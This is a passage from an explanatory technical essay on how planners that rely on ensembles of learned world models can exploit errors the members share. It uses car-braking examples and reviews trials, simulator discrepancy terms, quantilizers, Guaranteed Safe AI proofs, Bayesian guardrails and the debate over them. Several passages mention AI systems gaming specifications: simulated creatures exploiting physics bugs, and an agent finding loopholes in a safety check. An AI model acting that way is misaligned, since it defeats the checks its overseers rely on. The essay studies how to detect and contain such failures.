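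How well a diversification method works depends heavily on the unlabelled data. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, a method that asks a new classifier to contradict the previous one on every unlabelled input. If the wipers and the wetness reading conflict on every unlabelled drive, contradicting a wiper-based member always gives the right answer. If they conflict on only half the drives, contradicting that member gives the wrong answer on the other half. DivDis works best in this balanced case, because the wetness reading is then independent of the wipers.

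In their tests, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data didn't suit the method, even though they always used the most accurate classifier the method had found. Using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and using more than two classifiers didn't help meaningfully. An engineer who doesn't know which misleading pattern her ensemble's members have learned can't easily tell whether her unlabelled plans suit the method.

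### Training on one another's adversarial inputs

Adversarial inputs transfer partly because separately trained networks learn the same fragile features. DVERGE (2020) tries to make the image classifiers in an ensemble rely on different features. It alters an image until one member's internal representation of it resembles that of a different image, then trains the other members to give the altered image its original label. TRS (2021) penalises members whose loss gradients point in similar directions, and keeps the gradients small so that the loss changes smoothly.

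Later tests cast doubt on the robustness of ensembles trained for this kind of diversity. MORA, an attack published in 2022 that adjusts the weight of each member's gradient, fooled many ensembles that had looked robust against earlier attacks. DVERGE also depends on an altered photograph keeping its correct label, which the other members can learn from, whereas an altered braking plan has no such label.

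### What diversity cannot supply

Rewarding disagreement can help when a correct model fits the data but ordinary training doesn't find it. In the earlier example where training penalised curvature, every member predicted about 12.5 metres for a stop from 20 m/s, although some models that fitted the logs predicted up to 27 metres. A reward for disagreement at 20 m/s would push members towards both ends of the range. A planner that used the highest prediction would then allow enough room for the true 25 metres.

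If the logged stops lie between 5 and 15 m/s but every candidate is a straight line, the same reward achieves little. Ignoring measurement noise, the best line has a root-mean-square error of 0.47 metres on those stops and predicts 19.3 metres at 20 m/s. If the engineer accepts lines with errors up to 0.6 metres, their predictions range from 17.9 to 20.6 metres, all short of the 25 metres the car needs. To include a line that predicts 25 metres, she would have to accept an error of 1.7 metres, about 3.6 times that of the best line. The members' disagreement would give her no reason to accept such a poor fit.

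A missing variable sets a stricter limit. If no input records rain, a member must predict the same stopping distance for a hard stop that takes 25 metres on a dry road and one that takes 50 metres on a wet road. Its prediction is therefore wrong by at least 12.5 metres in one of the two cases. Training could force one member to predict 50 metres, even though this would contradict every logged hard stop. The members would then disagree equally on wet and dry roads, and a planner that penalised disagreement heavily enough would brake early on both.

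The engineer can add a wetness sensor or an equation for tyre grip so that diversity training can produce a correct model. Having another team write a model doesn't guarantee this, since separately written programs can leave out the same effect.

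## What can reveal or contain a shared error?

An ensemble's predictions alone can't reveal an error that all its members share, so an engineer needs information from outside the ensemble to find one. She can drive the car, fit a correction to measurements, read sensors, or use physical laws that every correct prediction obeys. She can also restrict the planner so that errors she hasn't found do less damage.

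### Trials of the plans the planner prefers

A few real trials can expose a large shared error if they test the plans that exploit it. Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits the error, and such a plan fails half the time. Five trials of randomly chosen plans have about a 0.25 per cent chance of including a failure. If the planner has chosen one of the bad plans, five trials of that plan have about a 97 per cent chance of including a failure.

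Showing that failures are rare takes far more trials. If $n$ independent trials each fail with probability $p$, all of them succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95 per cent confidence limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

So 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most one in a thousand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule in drug safety, where it gives an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had.

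Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, discuss such a test for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that the software fails on no more than one demand in a thousand requires 4,603 demands without a failure. The calculation assumes that the demands are independent and represent real use. Independence was plausible for the reactor because real demands are far apart in time, and the parties accepted that the utility's simulator could generate representative demands. For a car, 3,000 stops on one road on a dry afternoon would support a claim about that road in that weather, but not about rain.

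Trials can't show that a system fails as rarely as aircraft safety requires. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running continuously, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years.

Simulation can replace some trials if the engineer also measures how wrong it is. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a policy in $n$ situations both in reality, with results $Y_i$, and in simulation, with results $f_i$. They also run it in $N$ further situations in simulation only. One version of their estimate of real performance is

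$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i) .$$

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired runs, it succeeds 45 times in simulation and 35 times in reality, so the estimate is lowered by 20 percentage points to 70 per cent. This corrects for the simulator's average error on this policy, even if every other simulator has the same error. In robot experiments by Badithela and colleagues, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25 per cent, a modest gain. They also give an example where the simulator was too inaccurate to help. Their confidence interval holds for one fixed policy and one distribution of situations.

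### Why the bound lapses when the search continues

If the planner goes on searching after the test and finds a policy with a higher score, the clean trials don't apply to the new policy. The engineer can test that one too, but each new test is another chance to pass by luck. If every policy the planner submits fails slightly more often than once in 100 trials, each has just under a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the planner submits 50 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 92 per cent. Littlewood and Wright note that software tested often enough would likewise eventually pass, even if nobody fixed any faults.

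The simplest remedy is to run new trials for every policy and make each test stricter. An engineer testing ten policies in succession can keep the total risk of a wrong conclusion at 5 per cent by allowing 0.5 per cent per test. Each policy then needs about 5,300 trials without a failure to support a failure rate of at most one in a thousand, or about 53,000 trials for all ten. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) describes the equivalent approach for test datasets and notes that it usually requires a huge number of samples.

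Reusing one recorded test set takes less work, but its results become unreliable once they influence later choices, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). For $k$ quantities chosen in advance and $n$ test examples, the largest estimation error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). If each choice depends on earlier results, the error can grow as fast as $\sqrt{k/n}$. The same paper reports that heavy reuse has done less harm in practice, since the best models on one much-used test set also did well on newly collected data. A planner may be a harder case, because it searches systematically for whatever scores well.

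Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm that reveals less about the test set. If a result on the training data also holds on the test data, the algorithm only confirms this. Otherwise, it returns a value with added noise. This could help an engineer who uses the same recorded stops to compare many world models. It can't validate a new braking plan, because the recordings don't contain that plan's outcome.

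A failed trial should also make the next test harder. In a Bayesian version of the reactor test, Littlewood and Wright first require 4,602 demands without a failure. If the software fails on the 1,000th and the developers repair the fault, the new version must handle 5,635 further demands without a failure. They count the earlier successes as evidence for the new version and assume that the repair adds no new fault. Earlier successes are difficult to count for a planner, because it may choose completely different plans after retraining.

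### A term for the gap between simulator and reality

Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed in 2001 to treat a simulator's structural error as an unknown function and estimate it from measurements. In the notation of *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025), a measured outcome is

$$y(x) = y_h(x, \theta) + \tilde\delta(x) + \epsilon ,$$

where $y_h$ is the simulator's prediction with parameters $\theta$, $\epsilon$ is measurement noise and $\tilde\delta$ is the discrepancy that remains even with the best parameters. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave $\tilde\delta$ a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over functions that expresses how smooth and how large the discrepancy is likely to be. Without this term, fitting distorts $\theta$ to make up for the structural error.

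The difficulty is to separate the discrepancy from an error in the parameters. On the wet road from the earlier examples, the car needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 50 metres from 20 m/s, but the simulator assumes a constant deceleration $\theta$. At least two explanations fit both measurements exactly:

| Deceleration $\theta$ | Simulator's predictions | Discrepancy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 10 and 40 m | 0 and +10 m |
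| 4 m/s² | 12.5 and 50 m | −2.5 and 0 m |

*Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) calls this confounding inevitable. More data may not resolve it. The prior for the discrepancy can influence the estimated parameters no matter how much data the engineer collects, according to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026).

The choice between the two explanations makes little difference to the predicted stopping distance from 15 m/s. If the discrepancy varies linearly between the measured speeds, they predict 27.5 and 26.9 metres. In *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, Tuo and Wu (2017) likewise describe the method as unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for predicting physical outcomes.

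The choice matters a great deal at 30 m/s. If the discrepancy returns to zero far from the measurements, the predicted stopping distances are 90 and 112.5 metres. But if the tyres' grip keeps falling and the car slows by only 3 m/s² on average, it needs 150 metres. The discrepancy term therefore corrects a shared error near the measurements, but a planner can still move beyond them. An engineer can then take new measurements where the planner goes, as Chebotar and colleagues did when they ran each new policy on the robot.

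Measuring several outputs, or the same output under different conditions, can help separate the discrepancy from the parameters. It also guards against a second limitation. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) points out that a discrepancy fitted to one quantity doesn't show how the structural error affects another. For example, a correction for stopping distance doesn't correct the predicted brake temperature.

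### Sensors and physical laws

A sensor measures the world directly, so its reading doesn't contain the models' shared error. This is probably one reason Wang's lidar-based penalty prevented more collisions than the disagreement penalty. But a sensor that measures the result of an action can reveal the error too late. Suppose every model predicts a deceleration of 5 m/s² from 20 m/s, so the car starts braking 40 metres before a stop line. An accelerometer shows within half a second that the car is slowing by only 4 m/s². By then the car is 30.5 metres from the line at 18 m/s and needs 40.5 metres to stop. A brief test of the brakes further back would have given the same information in time.

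Physical laws can expose some errors before the car moves. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, recalls simulated creatures that learned to swim or move by exploiting errors in the simulator's collisions and numerical integration to gain free energy. An engineer could catch this by checking every predicted step against

$$E_{t+1} \le E_t + W_t ,$$

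where $E_t$ is the system's mechanical energy and $W_t$ is the work that motors and outside forces do on it during the step. The check compares each prediction with the law and not with the other predictions, so it works even if all members break the law in the same way.

A check for energy conservation can't detect a wrong prediction that conserves energy. For example, a 1,500-kilogram car at 20 m/s has 300 kilojoules of kinetic energy. Brakes can remove all of it with an average force of 12,000 newtons over 25 metres or 6,000 newtons over 50 metres. Both conserve energy, so the check can't show which stopping distance is right for a wet road.

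### Retraining where the planner acts

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, tested several ways to improve a world model that generates a video of what follows an action. They varied the share of training clips that show something other than a default action, setting it at 25 per cent (high support), 5 per cent (partial) or 0.5 per cent (low). They measured *regret*, the value a planner loses by not choosing the best available action, on a scale where a random action averages 1.

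The first remedy gives rare clips more weight in training. *Retargeting* then shifts the weights towards the actions the planner chooses. If a planner brakes hard in half its stops and the logged drivers did so in 1 per cent, each logged hard stop would count 50 times, unless the weights were capped. On a simulated task of pushing blocks across a table, with partial support, the first step lowered regret from 0.25 to 0.17 and retargeting lowered it to 0.14. With low support, regret stayed at 0.72 to 0.73 regardless of the weights. Reweighting helped with low support on two other tasks, but on a third, in which a robot arm pushes a block, it made the planner worse with partial and high support.

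New data made the largest difference at low support. Adding 300 clips of actions missing from the data reduced regret on the block-pushing task from 0.73 to 0.29. The same number of clips from the original source reduced it to 0.38, as did clips of the actions about which the model was most uncertain. A model can be confident about actions missing from its data, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to which clips to add. Clips of the action that the model ranked best reduced regret to 0.34. These clips correct the model where it overrates an action, but they may miss good actions that it underrates.

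Kim and colleagues also stress that more rollouts reduce variance but not bias, just as averaging over more stops in the earlier example left the shared 10-metre error unchanged. In their experiment, increasing the rollouts per action from one to 16 lowered regret from 0.17 to 0.12 with partial support, but left it above 0.68 with low support.

When both had the new clips, a pessimistic rule that used ten world models did almost as well at low support as the full method, with an average regret of 0.43 against 0.39. The clips therefore seem to account for most of the improvement there. All these methods assume that the clips record every variable that influenced both the actions and their outcomes. The earlier logs did not meet this assumption because they left out rain.

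### Shorter horizons

A shorter planning horizon gives errors fewer steps to build up, and the safe-horizon theorem shows that a small model error can't cause a large ranking mistake if the horizon is short enough. If each step has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a harmful error, a plan of $H$ steps contains at least one with probability $1 - 0.999^H$, which is about 1 per cent for 10 steps and 9.5 per cent for 100. But a car that replans at every step of a 100-step drive still takes all 100 steps, so a shorter horizon makes each plan more reliable without making the whole drive as safe as a single short plan.

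A planner with a short horizon doesn't account for later consequences. With a horizon of one second, a car at 20 m/s would first take account of a stop line about 20 metres away. The car needs 25 metres to stop on a dry road, so even with a perfect model it would cross the line at about 9 m/s (32 km/h). Many planners add an estimate of the future reward from the last predicted state. If that estimate comes from the same data as the models, it can contain their shared errors.

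### Staying close to the data

Another restriction keeps the planner near the behaviour in the log, where the models have had outcomes to learn from. Kim and colleagues' main planner chooses actions with probability

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid x) \propto \hat\pi_b(a \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\hat u(x,a)/\beta\big) ,$$

where $\hat\pi_b$ is the estimated logged behaviour and $\hat u$ the predicted value. A large $\beta$ keeps the planner close to the log, and a small one lets it follow the model.

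Too strong a restriction keeps a planner from using what the model has learned correctly. With high support, this planner had an average regret of 0.13, compared with 0.34 for TD3+BC, 0.49 for SPIBB and 0.68 for BCQ, three established methods that stay close to the data in other ways. The experiment probably exaggerates the harm such restrictions usually do, because the test situations required actions that were rare in the log, and the logged behaviour itself did almost as badly as random choice.

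Staying close to the data also relies on the log recording what made the behaviour safe. Suppose drivers braked hard in 10 per cent of stops, and only on dry roads, but the log doesn't record rain. A policy that matches this rate but can't detect rain will also brake hard in 10 per cent of stops on wet roads.

Even a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the logged behaviour can fail if the models enormously overrate a few plans. Suppose the drivers would choose a certain plan once in a million stops, and the models overrate its reward by 10,000. Raising the plan's probability to 1 per cent adds 100 to the average predicted reward but raises the divergence to only 0.08. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result for language models trained on a learned reward. If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed (extreme errors are relatively common),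 some policies earn arbitrarily high predicted reward without being more useful than the original model. The reward models measured in the paper appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty works better. The failure is also limited if a world model's rewards have a fixed maximum.

### Choosing at random among good plans

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* limits how often a planner can choose any particular plan. It starts from a base distribution $D$, such as the plans that human drivers would choose, and ranks them by predicted value. It then draws a plan at random from the top fraction $q$ of that distribution. No plan $a$ becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so for any cost $C(a) \ge 0$,

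$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_a Q(a)\,C(a) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,C(a) ,$$

where $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work from the research institute where she developed it, gives the result for two cases: a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one with $q = 0.01$ at most 100 times. A 0.1-quantilizer could choose the enormously overrated plan at most once in 100,000 stops.

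The bound holds even if nobody knows which plans the models overrate. In the earlier example of 10,000 equally good plans, all members overrated about ten of them by 3, and the planner almost always chose one of those ten. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ chooses at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, so it picks an overrated plan at most 10 per cent of the time. With $q = 0.1$, it chooses from the top 1,000, and the limit falls to 1 per cent.

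A quantilizer gives up the best plans along with the most overrated ones. When the true values and the shared errors both had a standard deviation of 1, a planner with five members found a plan worth 2.6 on average. A quantilizer would get about 1.8 with $q = 0.01$ and 1.2 with $q = 0.1$. The shared error of the chosen plan falls by the same amounts, so using a quantilizer is worthwhile mainly when a few plans are far worse than they look.

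Carey explains when the guarantee is useful. If the model never underrates a plan and overrates plans from the base distribution by at most $k$ on average, the quantilizer's real value is at least its predicted value minus $k/q$. If the model can underrate plans without limit, the guarantee no longer holds. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards, and they did better than full optimization on all three. They clearly beat imitation of the demonstrations on only one task and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

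Quantilizing repeatedly weakens the bound. If a planner quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with $q = 0.1$, a particular sequence of actions can become up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the base distribution. Ranking whole sequences and drawing once limits the factor to 10. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of quantilization for choosing a policy over many steps.

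Quantilization can also keep a trial result valid while the search continues. Suppose the engineer runs 3,000 trials of plans drawn from the base distribution and sees no failures. She can then say with 95 per cent confidence that these plans fail at a rate of at most one in 1,000. A 0.1-quantilizer on the same distribution would then have a failure rate of at most one in 100 stops, however the models rank the plans and however often she retrains them. This bound holds only while the base distribution and the driving conditions stay the same. To bound the quantilizer's own failure rate at one in 1,000, she would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

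## What does a safety proof checked against an ensemble establish?

An engineer who can't run enough trials to show that a plan is safe might try to prove it instead. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around such proofs, because tests can miss serious failures and rely on conditions in use resembling the test conditions. But a proof applies to a mathematical model of the world, so a proof checked against an ensemble shows that the plan is safe in each member.

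### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. The world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. For a car, the specification might be that it never crosses a stop line at a red light. A neural network that nobody understands can propose the braking plan, because the verifier only has to check the plan.

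Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods tend to be confidently wrong in new situations. They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1 of 5, and an ensemble of neural networks presumably would be too. Level 3 requires experts to audit the whole model, and level 4 requires a proof that it is a sound simplification of physical law.

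They also want the world model to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, where each possible model has a probability, and Knightian uncertainty, where there are no probabilities to assign. In the Knightian case, the world model returns a set of distributions, such as a credal set, and the specification has to hold for all of them.

### From the models to reality

Suppose the verifier shows that a plan causes harm with probability at most $d$ over $H$ steps in each of $M$ models. To draw a conclusion about the real world, the engineer also needs a limit on the models' error. Let $e$ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between one model's predicted distribution of the next state and the real distribution.

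Imagine running this model and reality side by side from the same state. Because the distance is at most $e$, one can draw the two next states jointly so that they are equal with probability at least $1-e$. While the two runs agree, the planner takes the same action in both. They therefore separate at some point in $H$ steps with probability at most $1-(1-e)^H$, which is never more than $He$. If they never separate, harm occurs in reality only if it also occurs in the model. Hence

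$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{harm}) \le d + 1-(1-e)^H \le d + He .$$

With $d = 0.001$, $e = 0.0005$ and $H = 1{,}000$, the simpler bound is 0.501 and the sharper one is 0.395. At ten steps per second, 1,000 steps cover 100 seconds of driving. The plan has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm in the model, but the proof can't exclude a chance of more than one in three that it causes harm in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same calculation in a footnote for a plan that is certain to meet its specification in the model. Such a plan meets its specification in reality with probability at least $(1-e)^H$, which is 0.61 with these values.

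For the simpler bound to fall to 0.002, $e$ would have to be one in a million. By the rule of three, the engineer would need about 3 million observations of a single state and action to show that an outcome missing from the model is that rare there.

Better mathematics can't remove the dependence on $H$ in general. Suppose the real car has a 0.0005 chance per step of hitting ice that the model leaves out, and ice always causes a crash. The car's chance of crashing within 1,000 steps is then 39 per cent, almost exactly the sharper bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about the corresponding bound on a policy's return, and tries to improve how the model learns.

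The bound is often pessimistic, though. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) points out that bounds of this kind approach 1 over long periods, although the true difference is usually much smaller. The bounds assume the largest possible error at every moment, even after many runs have reached their goal.

### What more members add

If member $i$ has error $e_i$ and the plan passes in every member, the real chance of harm is at most $d + H \min_i e_i$. Checking the plan in every member means the engineer doesn't have to know which one is closest to reality. A new member lowers the bound only if it is closer than all the others, so adding a hundred members that all leave out the ice doesn't change it. Adding one member with an error of 0.0001 to five with errors of 0.0005 lowers the bound from 0.501 to 0.101.

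The members' disagreement doesn't supply the missing limit, because the bound needs a maximum error and disagreement gives only a minimum.

Checking each member separately can also miss a failure that the members reveal together. Suppose an electric car with 50 kilowatt-hours of charge has to climb a mountain and then cross a cold plain:

| | Climb | Plain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15 kWh | 30 kWh | 45 kWh |
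| Model B | 30 kWh | 15 kWh | 45 kWh |
| Reality | 30 kWh | 30 kWh | 60 kWh |

The car arrives in both models but runs out of charge in reality. A verifier that can switch to the worse model at every stage finds the total of 60 and rejects the plan. This stricter check needs only at least one member, not necessarily the same one each time, to be within $e$ of reality for each state and action. It would also fail if both models underestimated the climb.

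Total variation is a poor measure for small errors in continuous quantities. A model that predicts exact speeds and is wrong by 0.04 m/s at every step has a total variation distance of 1 from reality, the largest possible, so the bound is useless even if the plan has a wide safety margin. If the model instead returns a range of speeds that always contains the true speed, and the plan is safe for every speed in the range, the proof also holds in reality, with no extra error term.

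### A cautious committee

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use Bayesian probabilities to decide which models a safety check should include. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. A majority vote might miss a danger, but the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is a safe upper limit, because it can't be lower than the correct member's prediction.

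Real theories are not equally plausible, so the method drops the least likely ones. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps theory $i$ if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of theory $i$ and all those ranked above it. Call the resulting set $I_t^\alpha$ at time $t$. If the true theory has prior probability $P(i^*)$ and $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

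$$P_{\text{true}}(\text{harm} \mid x) \le \max_{i \in I_t^\alpha} P_i(\text{harm} \mid x)$$

at every time $t$ and in every situation $x$.

The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability never rises on average as data arrive, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. If it never grows that much, the true theory's probability never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$, which is more than $\alpha$. No combined probability exceeds 1, so the true theory stays in the set. The data need not be independent, so the theorem still applies when a planner's own actions determine what it observes.

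The theorem requires the true theory to have a positive prior probability, which is the realizability assumption again. If that probability is zero, no positive $\alpha$ meets the condition. But the method can still detect some errors that ordinary ensembles share. The earlier logs left out rain, so a theory in which rain doubles the stopping distance fits them as well as one in which rain has no effect, and the ratio of the two theories' probabilities never changes. If someone has put the first theory among the candidates, a small enough $\alpha$ keeps it in the set, and the method predicts a high risk for late braking. Five networks trained on the logs would not include that theory.

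Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. A hidden list of ten binary digits determined each arm's average reward, and the player began by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. The machine exploded if a single reward exceeded a threshold, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. A guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a set limit. Each condition ran for 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls.

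With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged the risk over all theories. For 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95 per cent guarantee requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, presumably low enough that the guardrail would block nearly everything. The true theory was always among the candidates, so the experiment didn't test what happens when it is missing.

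Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10 per cent per pull. Taking that risk 25 times gives a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to correct for errors in the risk estimates, and how to prevent model exploitation of the safety check, where the agent that proposes actions finds loopholes in those estimates.

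### The dispute over adequate world models

Critics doubt that anyone can show a world model to be accurate enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that verifying a system against a world model doesn't solve the problem because "you've just moved it around a bit", and someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data on initial conditions.

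Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This second reply is weaker because the accurate model might exist only inside a neural network that nobody can audit.

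Nora Ammann, one of their co-authors, gives a more specific defence in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model has to be sound, meaning everything it implies is true, but it doesn't have to be exact. For example, it might imply only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Ammann limits the approach to fields that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what individual people do.

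The two sides also differ over machines that synthesize DNA. Hatfield-Dodds objects that nobody knows enough biology to prove a sequence safe for humans. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replies in a comment on Ammann's post that a biosafety board would list the safe sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. That proof is much easier, but it doesn't protect against a mistake in the list.

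In the same comments, a critic who attended the workshop where the proposal took shape calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound models are feasible. Another commenter asks how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology. But conservative models seem feasible where measurements or physical limits justify the range. For instance, an engineer might show that a car always brakes at 4 m/s² or more.

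As a further safeguard, Ammann proposes a monitor that compares observations with the model and hands control to a simpler backup when they differ. In one version, the main controller may act only while the backup could still bring the system to safety. Checking this also requires a model, and if that model underestimates the stopping distance on a wet road, the backup takes over too late.

### Verified braking and verified software

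*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extends verification to a car that brakes in response to camera images. A trained network generates the image that the camera would record in a given state. A few of the network's inputs stand for physical conditions such as lighting, each with a fixed range. The verifier then tries to prove that the car brakes safely for every combination of conditions in those ranges. Earlier models used random inputs with no physical meaning, so a proof about them didn't correspond to any clear range of conditions.

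On a version of the task with colour images, for which nobody had published verification results, the method divided the state space into regions and either proved a region safe or found a failure in it for over 80 per cent of the space. Akinwande and colleagues state that such a safety guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful. They trained the image model on simulated camera images and tested it against simulated images it had not seen. That test measures typical accuracy, so it doesn't give the maximum error $e$, and it can't reveal mistakes in the simulator.

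The largest public effort to develop the wider proposal is probably Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme dropped plans to develop specialised AI systems because general ones were improving faster than expected. It turned to open-source tools for building and checking proofs. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), made cybersecurity the initial focus. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, with £22 million in funding, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware.

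Software is a favourable case because people write the rules a program follows, so a model of it can be far more accurate than a model of a wet road. As evidence, Ammann cites an earlier US programme in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. The thesis is also meant to apply to physical systems such as energy networks and medical devices. As AI does more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.
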